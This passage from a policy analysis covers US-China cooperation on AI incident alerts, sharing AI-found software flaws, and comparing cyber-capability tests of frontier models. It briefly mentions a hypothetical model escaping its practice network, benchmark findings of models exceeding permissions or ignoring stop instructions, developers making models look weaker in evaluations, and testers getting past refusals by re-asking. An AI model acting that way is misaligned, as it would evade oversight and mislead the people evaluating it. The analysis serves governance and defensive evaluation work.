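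Such practice is rare. Qiao and colleagues found particularly clear gaps in cross-border information exchange and exercises among the 24 countries they assessed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Some security specialists also support the idea. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked incident sharing second in importance among ways to improve AI security and response plans third for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, and the rankings were about cooperation between companies and governments in general, which is easier than cooperation between rivals.

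### Would a government send the warning?

The government responsible for an incident often has the strongest reason not to report it. Even the nuclear convention has not solved this problem. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which researchers traced to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia never reported an accident. A government would be even less likely to use an AI channel to give an honest warning about its own deliberate cyberattack.

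Alerts are more promising for accidents and crimes, especially when the victim already has evidence. A Chinese provider with logs of the intrusion will keep investigating even if Washington does not reply. If the company responsible is American, Washington gains little by hiding an accident that Beijing may soon trace, and its silence could make the accident look deliberate. The case for silence is stronger when the victim has noticed nothing, as with the Medicare portal. In such cases, a legal duty on the company to report matters more.

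Logogram proposes a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. Governments would find that easier to accept, but neither could then accuse the other of breaking a promise by staying silent. A narrow duty to warn could cover the clearest case, in which a government learns that a company's AI system has entered computers in the other country. Other warnings could remain voluntary.

Neither side should treat a missing reply as proof of guilt, because the other side's officials may lack the authority to answer or may be waiting for a company's lawyers. In the hypothetical incident, the provider should replace its passwords and cut off the rented machines whether or not Washington answers. Beijing should look for other evidence before deciding that the United States has attacked.

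## Sharing software flaws found by AI across two legal systems

In the hypothetical incident, Washington's alert identified a flaw that might have no patch. Companies now use AI to find thousands of such flaws, and much of the faulty software runs in both countries. A bank in Shanghai and a hospital in Ohio may depend on the same encryption library. Both benefit when someone fixes a flaw in it, but whoever learns of the flaw first could attack anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

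### From discovery to patch

Coordinated disclosure usually starts when a researcher reproduces a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker confirms the flaw, judges its severity, and writes and tests a patch. If other companies package or host the software, the maker may send them the patch early under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until a set date. On that date the maker releases the patch with a public notice and a reference number called a CVE identifier, and users begin to install the patch.

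By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The first deadline stops a software maker from ignoring a report indefinitely, and the second gives users time to update. The schedule works only if people can repair flaws about as fast as researchers find them.

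Claude Mythos Preview finds them much faster than that. Anthropic had the model scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and published these totals for flaws of high or critical severity on 22 May 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
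| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (some unchecked, at their request) | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The number of patches was low partly because most of the 90-day periods were still running. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released without a notice. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 confirmed patches, including flaws of every severity. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

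Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported. Any exchange between the United States and China would draw on unreported flaws like these, and each country's law affects who gets to see them.

### China's two-day rule

China's internet regulator, police ministry and industry ministry issued rules on software flaws in July 2021, and these took effect that September (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023, *Sleight of hand*). According to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, the rules require reports to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days and forbid disclosure to foreign entities. The regulation itself is somewhat narrower. It requires makers of network products to report within two days and encourages other people to report what they find. It also lets anyone tell a foreign maker about a flaw in the maker's own product, so a researcher in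 Shenzhen can still report a Windows flaw to Microsoft.

Alibaba's experience suggests that officials expect more than the minimum. In 2021 its cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging program that developers use worldwide. The industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months, apparently because Alibaba had not reported the flaw to it directly and promptly. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) cautions that the legal basis for the penalty is unclear.

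Reports to the industry ministry also reach other parts of the state. In an interview with the radio programme The World (2024) about the *Sleight of hand* study, the researcher said that military and intelligence institutions take part in the Chinese flaw databases. The researcher compared this to making American companies report flaws to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and then telling the CIA and the NSA to work with CISA on the database.

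This is good evidence that intelligence officers can see the reports, but it is harder to show how they use them. The USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, asserts that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) cites a Microsoft report as a sign that fears of stockpiling had "likely been realised". But Microsoft observes attacks and does not see the ministry's files, so it has to infer where an attacker got a flaw.

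Leaked chat records from the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon are more direct evidence, though they concern a different ministry. In the chats, employees discussed asking the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, who studied the files, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.

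### How Washington decides whether to keep a flaw

American law generally does not require companies to report newly found flaws to the government. When the government finds or buys a flaw itself, it has to choose between telling the software's maker and keeping the flaw for spying or police work. Officials make that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. Representatives of intelligence, defence and civilian agencies consider how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how useful the flaw would be to the government, and how likely others are to find it. Recorded Future says the process "generally favors disclosure".

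A foreign government has few ways to check this. Officials seldom discuss individual decisions, and agreements with private suppliers or foreign partners can keep a flaw from being disclosed. The Chinese government also remembers WannaCry, a worm that used an exploit leaked from the NSA to spread through computers in China and many other countries in 2017.

Chinese law therefore gives the state early knowledge of flaws that companies find, while the American process governs flaws the government already knows about. In both countries, an official can decide to leave the public unprotected. But an American company that tells a Chinese partner about a flaw has a specific legal reason to expect that the Chinese government will learn of it, and Microsoft acted on that expectation in 2025.

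### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008 Microsoft has run the Microsoft Active Protections Program, through which it tells security companies about flaws before making them public, so that the companies can prepare defences for their customers. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that the programme had about 100 members, who could get up to five days' notice. About a dozen were Chinese. Microsoft expelled one Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, in 2012 for leaking a working demonstration of an attack.

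In summer 2025, attackers broke into more than 400 systems through flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft program that organisations use to store and share documents. Their targets included the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups linked to China, and China denied involvement, according to TMCnet's *Microsoft Probes Potential MAPP Leak Following SharePoint Breaches*.

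Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* that Microsoft had warned members of the programme about SharePoint on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. He thought someone in the programme had most likely used the warnings to build the exploits. The timing makes a leak plausible, but attackers might have found the flaws on their own, and Microsoft did not name a culprit.

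Microsoft's response did not depend on finding one. In July it limited the early warnings it gives members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to a spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those members no longer receive demonstration code. Windows Central reports that they instead get a general written description when the patch is released. A Chinese security company can still help its customers after a patch comes out, but it no longer gets early warning.

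### Who could use Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a model that it considered too dangerous to release publicly. About 50 organisations took part at first, including a dozen large technology partners. In the first month, they found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them in the partners' own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in Firefox 148.

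The programme grew in June, when Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. This brought the total to about 200, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new organisations would have to meet its security requirements and that most provide critical infrastructure, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect over 100 million people.

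None of the partners was Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had turned down the Chinese think tank that asked for access. Anthropic did not explain the absence of Chinese partners in either of its updates. Many large Chinese companies would easily have met the test of affecting 100 million people. China's reporting rules are one likely obstacle, since a Chinese software maker that used Mythos on its own products would have had two days to tell the ministry about any flaws the model found. Politics is another likely obstacle, because Anthropic consulted the US government about the expansion, and Washington soon restricted foreign access to the company's strongest models.

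Chinese institutions might have had doubts of their own. A bank that scans its code with an American company's model may have to let that company see the code. Some Chinese experts already worry that joint safety tests could become a way to collect intelligence, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

China still gains something from Glasswing. When Mozilla repairs Firefox or volunteers repair an open-source library, Chinese users can install the same patch as everyone else. The exclusion matters more for software made and used mainly in China, which none of the partners has much reason to scan. Chinese developers may soon be able to scan that software with their own models. In May, Amodei put Chinese models six to twelve months behind Mythos. If a Chinese company ran a programme like Glasswing, American software makers would probably hesitate to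 join, because the two-day rule might apply to whatever it found in their products.

### The PHP embargo

In October 2026 an embargo on a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, failed without government involvement. A developer had noticed signs of a memory problem in 2024, but nobody then knew how to exploit it, and every possible fix risked breaking something else. The security team needed consensus and could not reach it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

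AI made the problem urgent. The security company Calif audited PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, and on 11 August it reported a way to run an attacker's code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The maintainers prepared a patch and shared it in advance with close to 100 vendors. These are the main events of the last week, with times in universal time:

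| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 October | A researcher tells the software company Chainguard that something is coming in PHP. Chainguard finds the flaw that night with an AI model. |
| 17 October | An unknown attacker tries to use the flaw on an Amazon decoy server. |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE identifiers of two PHP flaws appear online. The maintainers move the release from 22 to 21 October. |
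| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake. It deletes the video, but copies spread. |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed versions of PHP without waiting for the release. |
| 14:00 | The maintainers release the patches. |

The foundation believes Chainguard's early release helped attackers, because they could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security vendors had confirmed attacks and that disclosure guidelines allow an early release in such cases. A board member of the foundation replied that people had only been probing. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, agrees with the foundation, arguing that somebody is always probing.

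Nobody has shown where the attacker of 17 October got the exploit, and Amazon's account, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, leaves the question open. The attacker may have heard about the flaw from one of the vendors, or may have worked it out with an AI model, as Chainguard's staff did in a single night with only a hint and a basic prompt. A rival intelligence service with a good model could do the same, even if every recipient kept the secret.

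Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, judged that website owners had largely avoided the wave of mass hacking that many people feared. One explanation is that the exploit worked well on a quiet test machine but poorly on a busy server, where other visitors' requests kept rearranging the memory it needed. But on 25 October, four days after the release, researchers at the security company Dream found traces of what appeared to be a Chinese campaign that had used AI to take over 25 servers, some of them in a system affiliated with the US government.

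If Dream is right, the attackers may not have needed an early warning, because many servers remained unpatched. Some will stay unpatched because they run versions of PHP that the project no longer fixes. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites a scan of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of which reported such versions.

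### The chance of a leak

An embargo becomes riskier with every extra recipient and every extra day. Suppose that *n* organisations know about a flaw for *t* days, and that each has the same small chance *p* of leaking it on any given day. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ

As an invented example, take 150 recipients, 45 days and a daily chance of 0.0001 each. There are 150 × 45 = 6,750 opportunities for a leak. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 6,750 times, or about 51%, so the chance of a leak is about 49%. With the same daily chance, other arrangements give:

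| Recipients | Days | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 45 | 49% |
| 150 | 7 | 10% |
| 20 | 45 | 9% |
| 2 | 45 | 0.9% |

These figures are for one flaw. If the 150 organisations held ten flaws at once, and each flaw's chance of leaking were independent of the others, the chance of at least one leaking would be 99.9%. This is a serious problem for a programme that finds thousands of flaws.

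Real recipients also differ, and a single untrustworthy one can matter more than dozens of careful ones. Suppose one more organisation joins the first group, and its government has an even chance of learning about the flaw and attacking with it. The chance of a leak or an attack then rises from 49% to about 75%. Nobody knows the true probability for a Chinese or an American recipient.

### Four ways to handle shared flaws

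Washington and Beijing have at least four ways to handle flaws in software they both use. The main test is whether a recipient could use a flaw to attack before others had patched it.

| Option | What the other side learns before the patch is public | Could it use that to attack first? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Nothing | No, though it may find the flaw itself | Each side may leave the other exposed |
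| Simultaneous release | At most, that an update is coming | Only if the hint leads it to the flaw | No time to prepare defences |
| Exchange between CERTs, for open-source software | Details of the flaw | Yes, after protecting its own systems | Each CERT must keep secrets from its own government |
| Neutral clearing house | Nothing, if the house keeps its secrets | Only by breaking in or recruiting someone inside | One office holds a large stock of flaws |

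**No sharing** gives nobody a head start, but it lets each government keep secret a flaw in software that both countries use. A government that does so is betting that the other side won't find the flaw. At least three teams found the PHP flaw within about ten weeks, so that bet looks riskier than it did before AI could search code. An official who accepts this reasoning has a self-interested reason to get the flaw fixed.

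With simultaneous release, software makers would publish patches to everyone at an agreed hour, and the two governments would urge operators to install them. Microsoft already treats Chinese security companies in roughly this way. Neither country would get a head start, but there would still be a patch gap, during which attackers can exploit the flaws in systems that haven't been updated. Governments could narrow this gap by telling operators in advance when to have staff ready, but they should avoid naming the software, because a similar hint was enough for Chainguard to work out a flaw.

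The third option is for the two national CERTs to share flaws in open-source software only. Both countries depend on this software, and because anyone can read its code, neither side would have to reveal a company's secrets. The CERTs could also spare volunteer maintainers some duplicate reports. PHP's security team had dealt with more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports since July. Cryptography could let the CERTs find out which flaws both already know about without showing each other the rest.

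However, it does badly on the main test, because a government that learned of an unpatched flaw could quietly protect its own networks and then attack. American officials would expect the Chinese CERT to share what it received with intelligence officers, and Chinese officials would have a similar fear about Washington. With only two recipients, the sender would at least know whom to suspect after an attack, but the evidence would be weak because a third party's model could have found the same flaw. The two CERTs would do better to wait for the patch and then exchange signs of attack, temporary protections and lists of affected products.

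A clearing house could keep the details from both governments. Researchers would report flaws to an office in a third country, and its staff would check the reports, remove duplicates and tell only the product's maker. Chinese law makes this difficult. The regulation's exception for foreign recipients covers only the maker, so a Chinese researcher would need permission to report a flaw to the office. A Chinese maker would also still have to tell the ministry within two days of hearing from the office. The office's collection of flaws would be a target for intelligence services too. The office could reduce that risk by accepting only a few flaws at a time and deleting each one after the maker confirmed receipt.

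Simultaneous release is the most practical place to start, because neither government has to trust the other with an unpatched flaw. The two CERTs could try it with a routine update to a popular open-source library, where a leak would do little harm, and compare how quickly operators in each country installed it.

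## What tests of cyber capability measure, and how two states could compare results

How urgently operators need to install a patch depends partly on how well attackers' AI models can exploit the flaw it fixes. An escaped model is more worrying if it can take over a network than if it can only look around in one. Governments and companies test models for these skills, but they use different tests, and nobody has an exact way to convert scores on one into scores on another. Any agreement about "dangerous" models would need at least a rough way to do so.

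### Five kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a set of questions. A tester might ask a model which of four commands lists the programs running on a computer, and count the right answers. This measures knowledge, which an attacker needs but which is not enough to break into a network. AISI started in 2023 by questioning models in chat and moved to practical tasks as the models improved, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

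In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to break in to read it. Scoring is simple because the model either has the flag or doesn't. Other short tests use real flaws that are already public. ExploitBench, one of about fifteen tests that Epoch AI combined into an index, describes 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each of 16 capabilities it gains on the way to running an attacker's code.

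Real intrusions take many steps, so testers also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of vulnerable machines. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route to full control that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether the model could get in from outside.

A tester can also ask a model to find unknown flaws in real software. This is the closest test to what attackers and defenders want from a model. Testers can count the confirmed flaws and the false alarms, but they cannot say what share of the flaws the model found, because nobody knows how many there are.

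The fifth kind of test measures how much a model helps a person. Researchers give two similar groups the same hacking task and let only one group use the model. If 30 of 100 people succeed without it and 45 of 100 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. These studies are directly relevant to what criminals could do, but they are slow and need new volunteers for each model. They also don't cover attacks that a model carries out alone, which are the subject of the results below.

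### What Mythos Preview could do

In April 2026 AISI found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a network with industrial controls. It got stuck in that network's ordinary computer systems, so the result provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

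Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to the review, some people had argued that the two models were equally good because some testers had used the earlier of two versions of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The stronger April version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts when AISI tested it. If a government reported only the name "Mythos Preview", its counterpart would therefore not know which version's results applied.

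The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was above its 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

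In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), XBOW, a security company that used the model, said it sometimes overstated the practical importance of what it found. Palo Alto Networks used several frontier models, and about 30% of their findings were false positives at first, but that share fell once the company had adapted the models to its own products. A tester who knows the software well can therefore get better results from the same model than an outsider can.

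Newer models have since gone further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to control. Both OpenAI models took control of it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Success on Zero Energy can't be attributed to following a planted route, as sceptics could argue about success on The Last Ones, which had one.

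### Chinese models on British and American tests

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so foreign governments can download and test them. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V3.1 in 2025, the model lagged furthest behind the best American models in software engineering and cyber tasks.

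The gap has narrowed from the six to ten months seen for most of 2025. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. The same month, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). These are the main results on The Last Ones. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each.

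| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first test | 22 | 3 |
| Best American models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits. It never ran its own code by exploiting any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best models did so for 20 on average. A third tester, the AI security company Irregular, reached a similar judgement. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, but had no confirmed success against real software.

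Moonshot said in October that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. It said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new cyber ranges, though neither model could finish the hardest one.

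The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI's models were already ahead of Mythos 5. But the result suggests that removing the data left much of the ability in place. Attacking a network requires programming, planning and recovering from mistakes, and a developer cannot remove those skills without making the model worse at ordinary work. The result also shows why a government would want a test result as well as a company's description of its safeguards.

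### What Chinese testers have published

Much less is public about Chinese tests of hacking ability. In July 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, updated their framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", which no model should cross. The laboratory reported in July 2025 that none of the models it had tested crossed its yellow line for cyberattacks. That was nine months before Mythos Preview, so the result doesn't show what current models can do.

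The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance runs a set of tests called ForesightSafety Bench, which uses simulated operating systems and databases. Qiao and colleagues, whose report the institute helped to lead, cite the benchmark's finding that some models exceed their permissions or ignore a person's instruction to stop. The tests are relevant to accidents, though they do not measure hacking skill. In the invented incident at the Chinese cloud provider, tests like these would have helped to predict whether the model would leave its practice network, and tests of hacking skill would have helped to predict how far it would get.

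Chinese ministries or companies may have tested hacking ability thoroughly without publishing the results. Testing American closed models is harder for them than for AISI and CAISI, which measured those models with their safeguards switched off. That requires the developer's cooperation, which a Chinese institute would be unlikely to get. It could therefore test only the public version of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, whose safeguards would block many of the questions.

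### Why the same model gets different scores

Some of the variation in results comes from how many tokens testers let a model use. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress on the ranges up to the 100-million-token limit, and expected further progress beyond it. A tester who stopped at ten million tokens would report a weaker model. The same number of tokens also costs different amounts with different models. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a criminal could make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model.

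Scores depend just as much on the number of attempts. AISI reports how often a model succeeds on a single try, while OpenAI counts one of its own ranges as solved if any of 16 tries succeeds. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten would score 10% by AISI's method and 81% by OpenAI's. The first figure is more useful to someone who expects an attacker to be caught after one failure, and the second to someone who expects the attacker to keep trying.

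Small samples add uncertainty. The same model would fail all ten runs of a range about 35% of the time, so a zero in the table does not prove that a model cannot do the task.

Tests also differ in their conditions and scoring. ExploitBench leaves the software's standard defences on, while a larger test called ExploitGym turns them off. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, but its makers think only 60–70% of them can be exploited in the way the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treats 65%, or about 584 flaws, as a perfect score. A model that exploited 300 flaws would score 33% out of all 898, but 51% on Epoch AI's scale.

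CAISI combines results from many tasks on one scale, similar to a chess rating. If one model is *d* points above another, its odds of solving a task are 10^(*d*/400) times as high. When the weaker model solves half of the tasks at some level of difficulty (odds of one to one), a model 200 points higher solves 76% of them and one 400 points higher solves 91% (odds of ten to one). The scale allows comparisons between models that took different tests, but these are only as good as the underlying tasks allow. Kimi K3's rating came from ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than the others.

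A developer can make a model look harmless by setting a low token limit, supplying poor tools or giving up at the first refusal. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks in AISI's tests, and the testers got past this by asking again. An American company might want to stay below a threshold that brings government scrutiny, and a Chinese company might want to avoid export controls. A company that sells security services has a reason to make its model look more capable than it is. Even honest testers can underestimate a model. AISI thinks it probably did so slightly with open-weight models, because it did not try to adapt its methods to them.

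The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that the behaviour and security of Chinese models could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Part of the committee's report is classified, so outsiders cannot assess all of its evidence. If the committee is right, a good score on a shared test would not prove that a model was safe to use, though it could still show what the model could attack.

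Finally, tests become less useful as models improve. When several models get nearly every task right, the test can no longer show which is best, and Mythos Preview had already reached this point on two widely used benchmarks. AISI also measures how long a task, in expert working time, models can complete with 80% success. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. Even at a 4.7-month doubling time, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, so if two governments spent a year negotiating a threshold, every new model might exceed it by the time they agreed.

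### Joint tests without China

Even close allies need practice to get comparable results. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to Claude Opus 4.6's. AISI found the same on its short tasks, but on its cyber ranges it put the model level with Opus 4.5, which is three months older. Both institutes were probably right about what they measured, but an official who saw only the range result would think the Chinese company was further behind than one who saw only CAISI's result.

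Several governments have worked on this since 2024 through what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1. An exercise in July 2025 covered AI agents, including their hacking skills, and focused more on how to run such tests than on which model scored best. In February 2026 the network, by then renamed to emphasise measurement and evaluation, published the practices its members had agreed on for automated tests. Qiao and colleagues cite this work and note that evaluations of the same model can reach different conclusions if they use different risk categories and benchmarks.

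China is not a member of the network. Its testers can read what the network publishes, but they have not worked with American testers to find out why two teams got different results from the same model. That experience matters because the causes are often mundane, such as a token limit or a tool that failed to install, and a rival government might easily mistake the difference for bad faith.

### The classified American benchmark

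The United States has made comparison harder by keeping its definition of a "covered frontier model" secret. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for companies developing frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Mullick (2026) reports in *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* that the order also created classified benchmarks for advanced models. A model's result on these benchmarks decides whether it meets the definition. The NSA has a leading role in the testing, and its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

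There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Publishing them would reveal which attacks worry the NSA and let companies train models to fail or pass them. But secrecy causes problems at home too. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the administration had not published the framework, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argued that the public should have evidence it can verify, rather than having to accept AI's results on "institutional faith".

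Beijing has even less reason for trust. If Washington proposed that both sides report incidents involving covered frontier models, Chinese officials could not tell which of their own models were covered, and they might suspect that Washington had chosen the criteria to favor American companies. American negotiators could not show them the test to address that suspicion.

The two governments could instead agree on a separate public threshold for the incident channel. It might, for example, cover any model that finishes The Last Ones in at least five of ten runs, with 100 million tokens and its safeguards off. On the July results, that would include the best American models and exclude Kimi K3. It would also have excluded Mythos Preview on its first test, although Anthropic considered that model too dangerous to release. A model that finishes the range only 30% of the time would still have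 a 15% chance of meeting the threshold by luck. More runs would reduce that chance, but developers could still train for a public test, and officials would have to replace it every few months.

A capability threshold is therefore a poor test of whether to send an alert. A model that has broken into a hospital's network warrants an alert even if it is weak, and high capability alone is not a reason to send one. The threshold is more useful for deciding which models need extra precautions before anyone runs them.

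### What the two governments could exchange

The two countries already describe many of the same risks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese, in their original languages. It rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and found moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, model evaluations and adversarial testing. Both countries wanted standard evaluations and mentioned AI's use in cyberattacks, but usually had different tests in mind. American documents focused on whether a model would make someone more able to do harm, while Chinese ones focused more often on whether it would produce forbidden content. One Chinese benchmark put hazardous chemicals in the same broad category as gambling and pornography.

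A content test measures whether a model refuses to write malware, while a capability test measures whether any malware it writes works. A model could pass a content test and still be highly dangerous once someone removed its safeguards, which is easy to do with open weights.

The study's documents date from 2024 or earlier, and many of the American passages came from an order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. The World Internet Conference report by Qiao and colleagues, from November 2026, is closer to the American approach. It recommends tests of dangerous capabilities before release and separates a model's underlying abilities from the risk that remains after safeguards. It proposes that countries share:

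- categories of risk;
- the conditions of a test;
- a format for presenting results;
- test tasks and severity levels for the most serious risks.

Under the report's proposal, countries would begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and might later accept each other's results. This is encouraging, but it is not Chinese policy. Chinese researchers wrote most of the report, with a Cambridge academic among those leading the work, and it disclaims any official position. It also leaves out military AI.

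None of the first three items requires a government to reveal an attack. The published test of Kimi K3 gives an idea of what a shared form could contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk category | Unaided attack on a company network |
| Model | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| Starting point | Already has access to the network |
| Effort | Ten runs, up to 100 million tokens each |
| Safeguards | The developer's own, which did not stop the test |
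| Result | Step 17 of 32 on average; one complete attack |
| Missing from the test | Active defenders, and any penalty for setting off alarms |
| Judgement | Can attack small, weakly defended networks once inside |

The form leaves out the range's security flaws and the route through it, which a tester would want to keep secret so the range can be reused. The entry on what the test lacked is as important as the score, because without it a reader might conclude that Kimi K3 could take over a well-defended bank.

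Severity levels are harder to define because a model can reach a higher level without reaching a lower one. A single scale might rank writing an exploit for a known flaw lowest, then taking over a weak network, then taking over a well-defended one. Kimi K3 completed one attack on a simulated network but missed the lowest level because it never ran its own code in ExploitBench. The two governments would do better to set separate levels for each skill than to argue over a single rating.

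Officials could start this work when the two sides exchange practices for testing models before release, as Bessent expects them to. The talks between government testers that MacCarthy and Schonander propose would also suit it. Draft export controls that Beijing published in October are a new obstacle. They would restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to ChinaTechNews. A test package that included such a tool might therefore need a licence, but forms and test conditions probably would not.

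The two states could also compare their secret tests without revealing them. American and Chinese testers would each download the same few open-weight models, run their own tests and report which models exceeded their own danger threshold. Suppose Chinese testers reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was just above their threshold and GLM-5.2 well below it. American testers could look at how both models scored on the American tests and estimate what level of capability Beijing considered dangerous. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured the same nuclear explosions by two methods.

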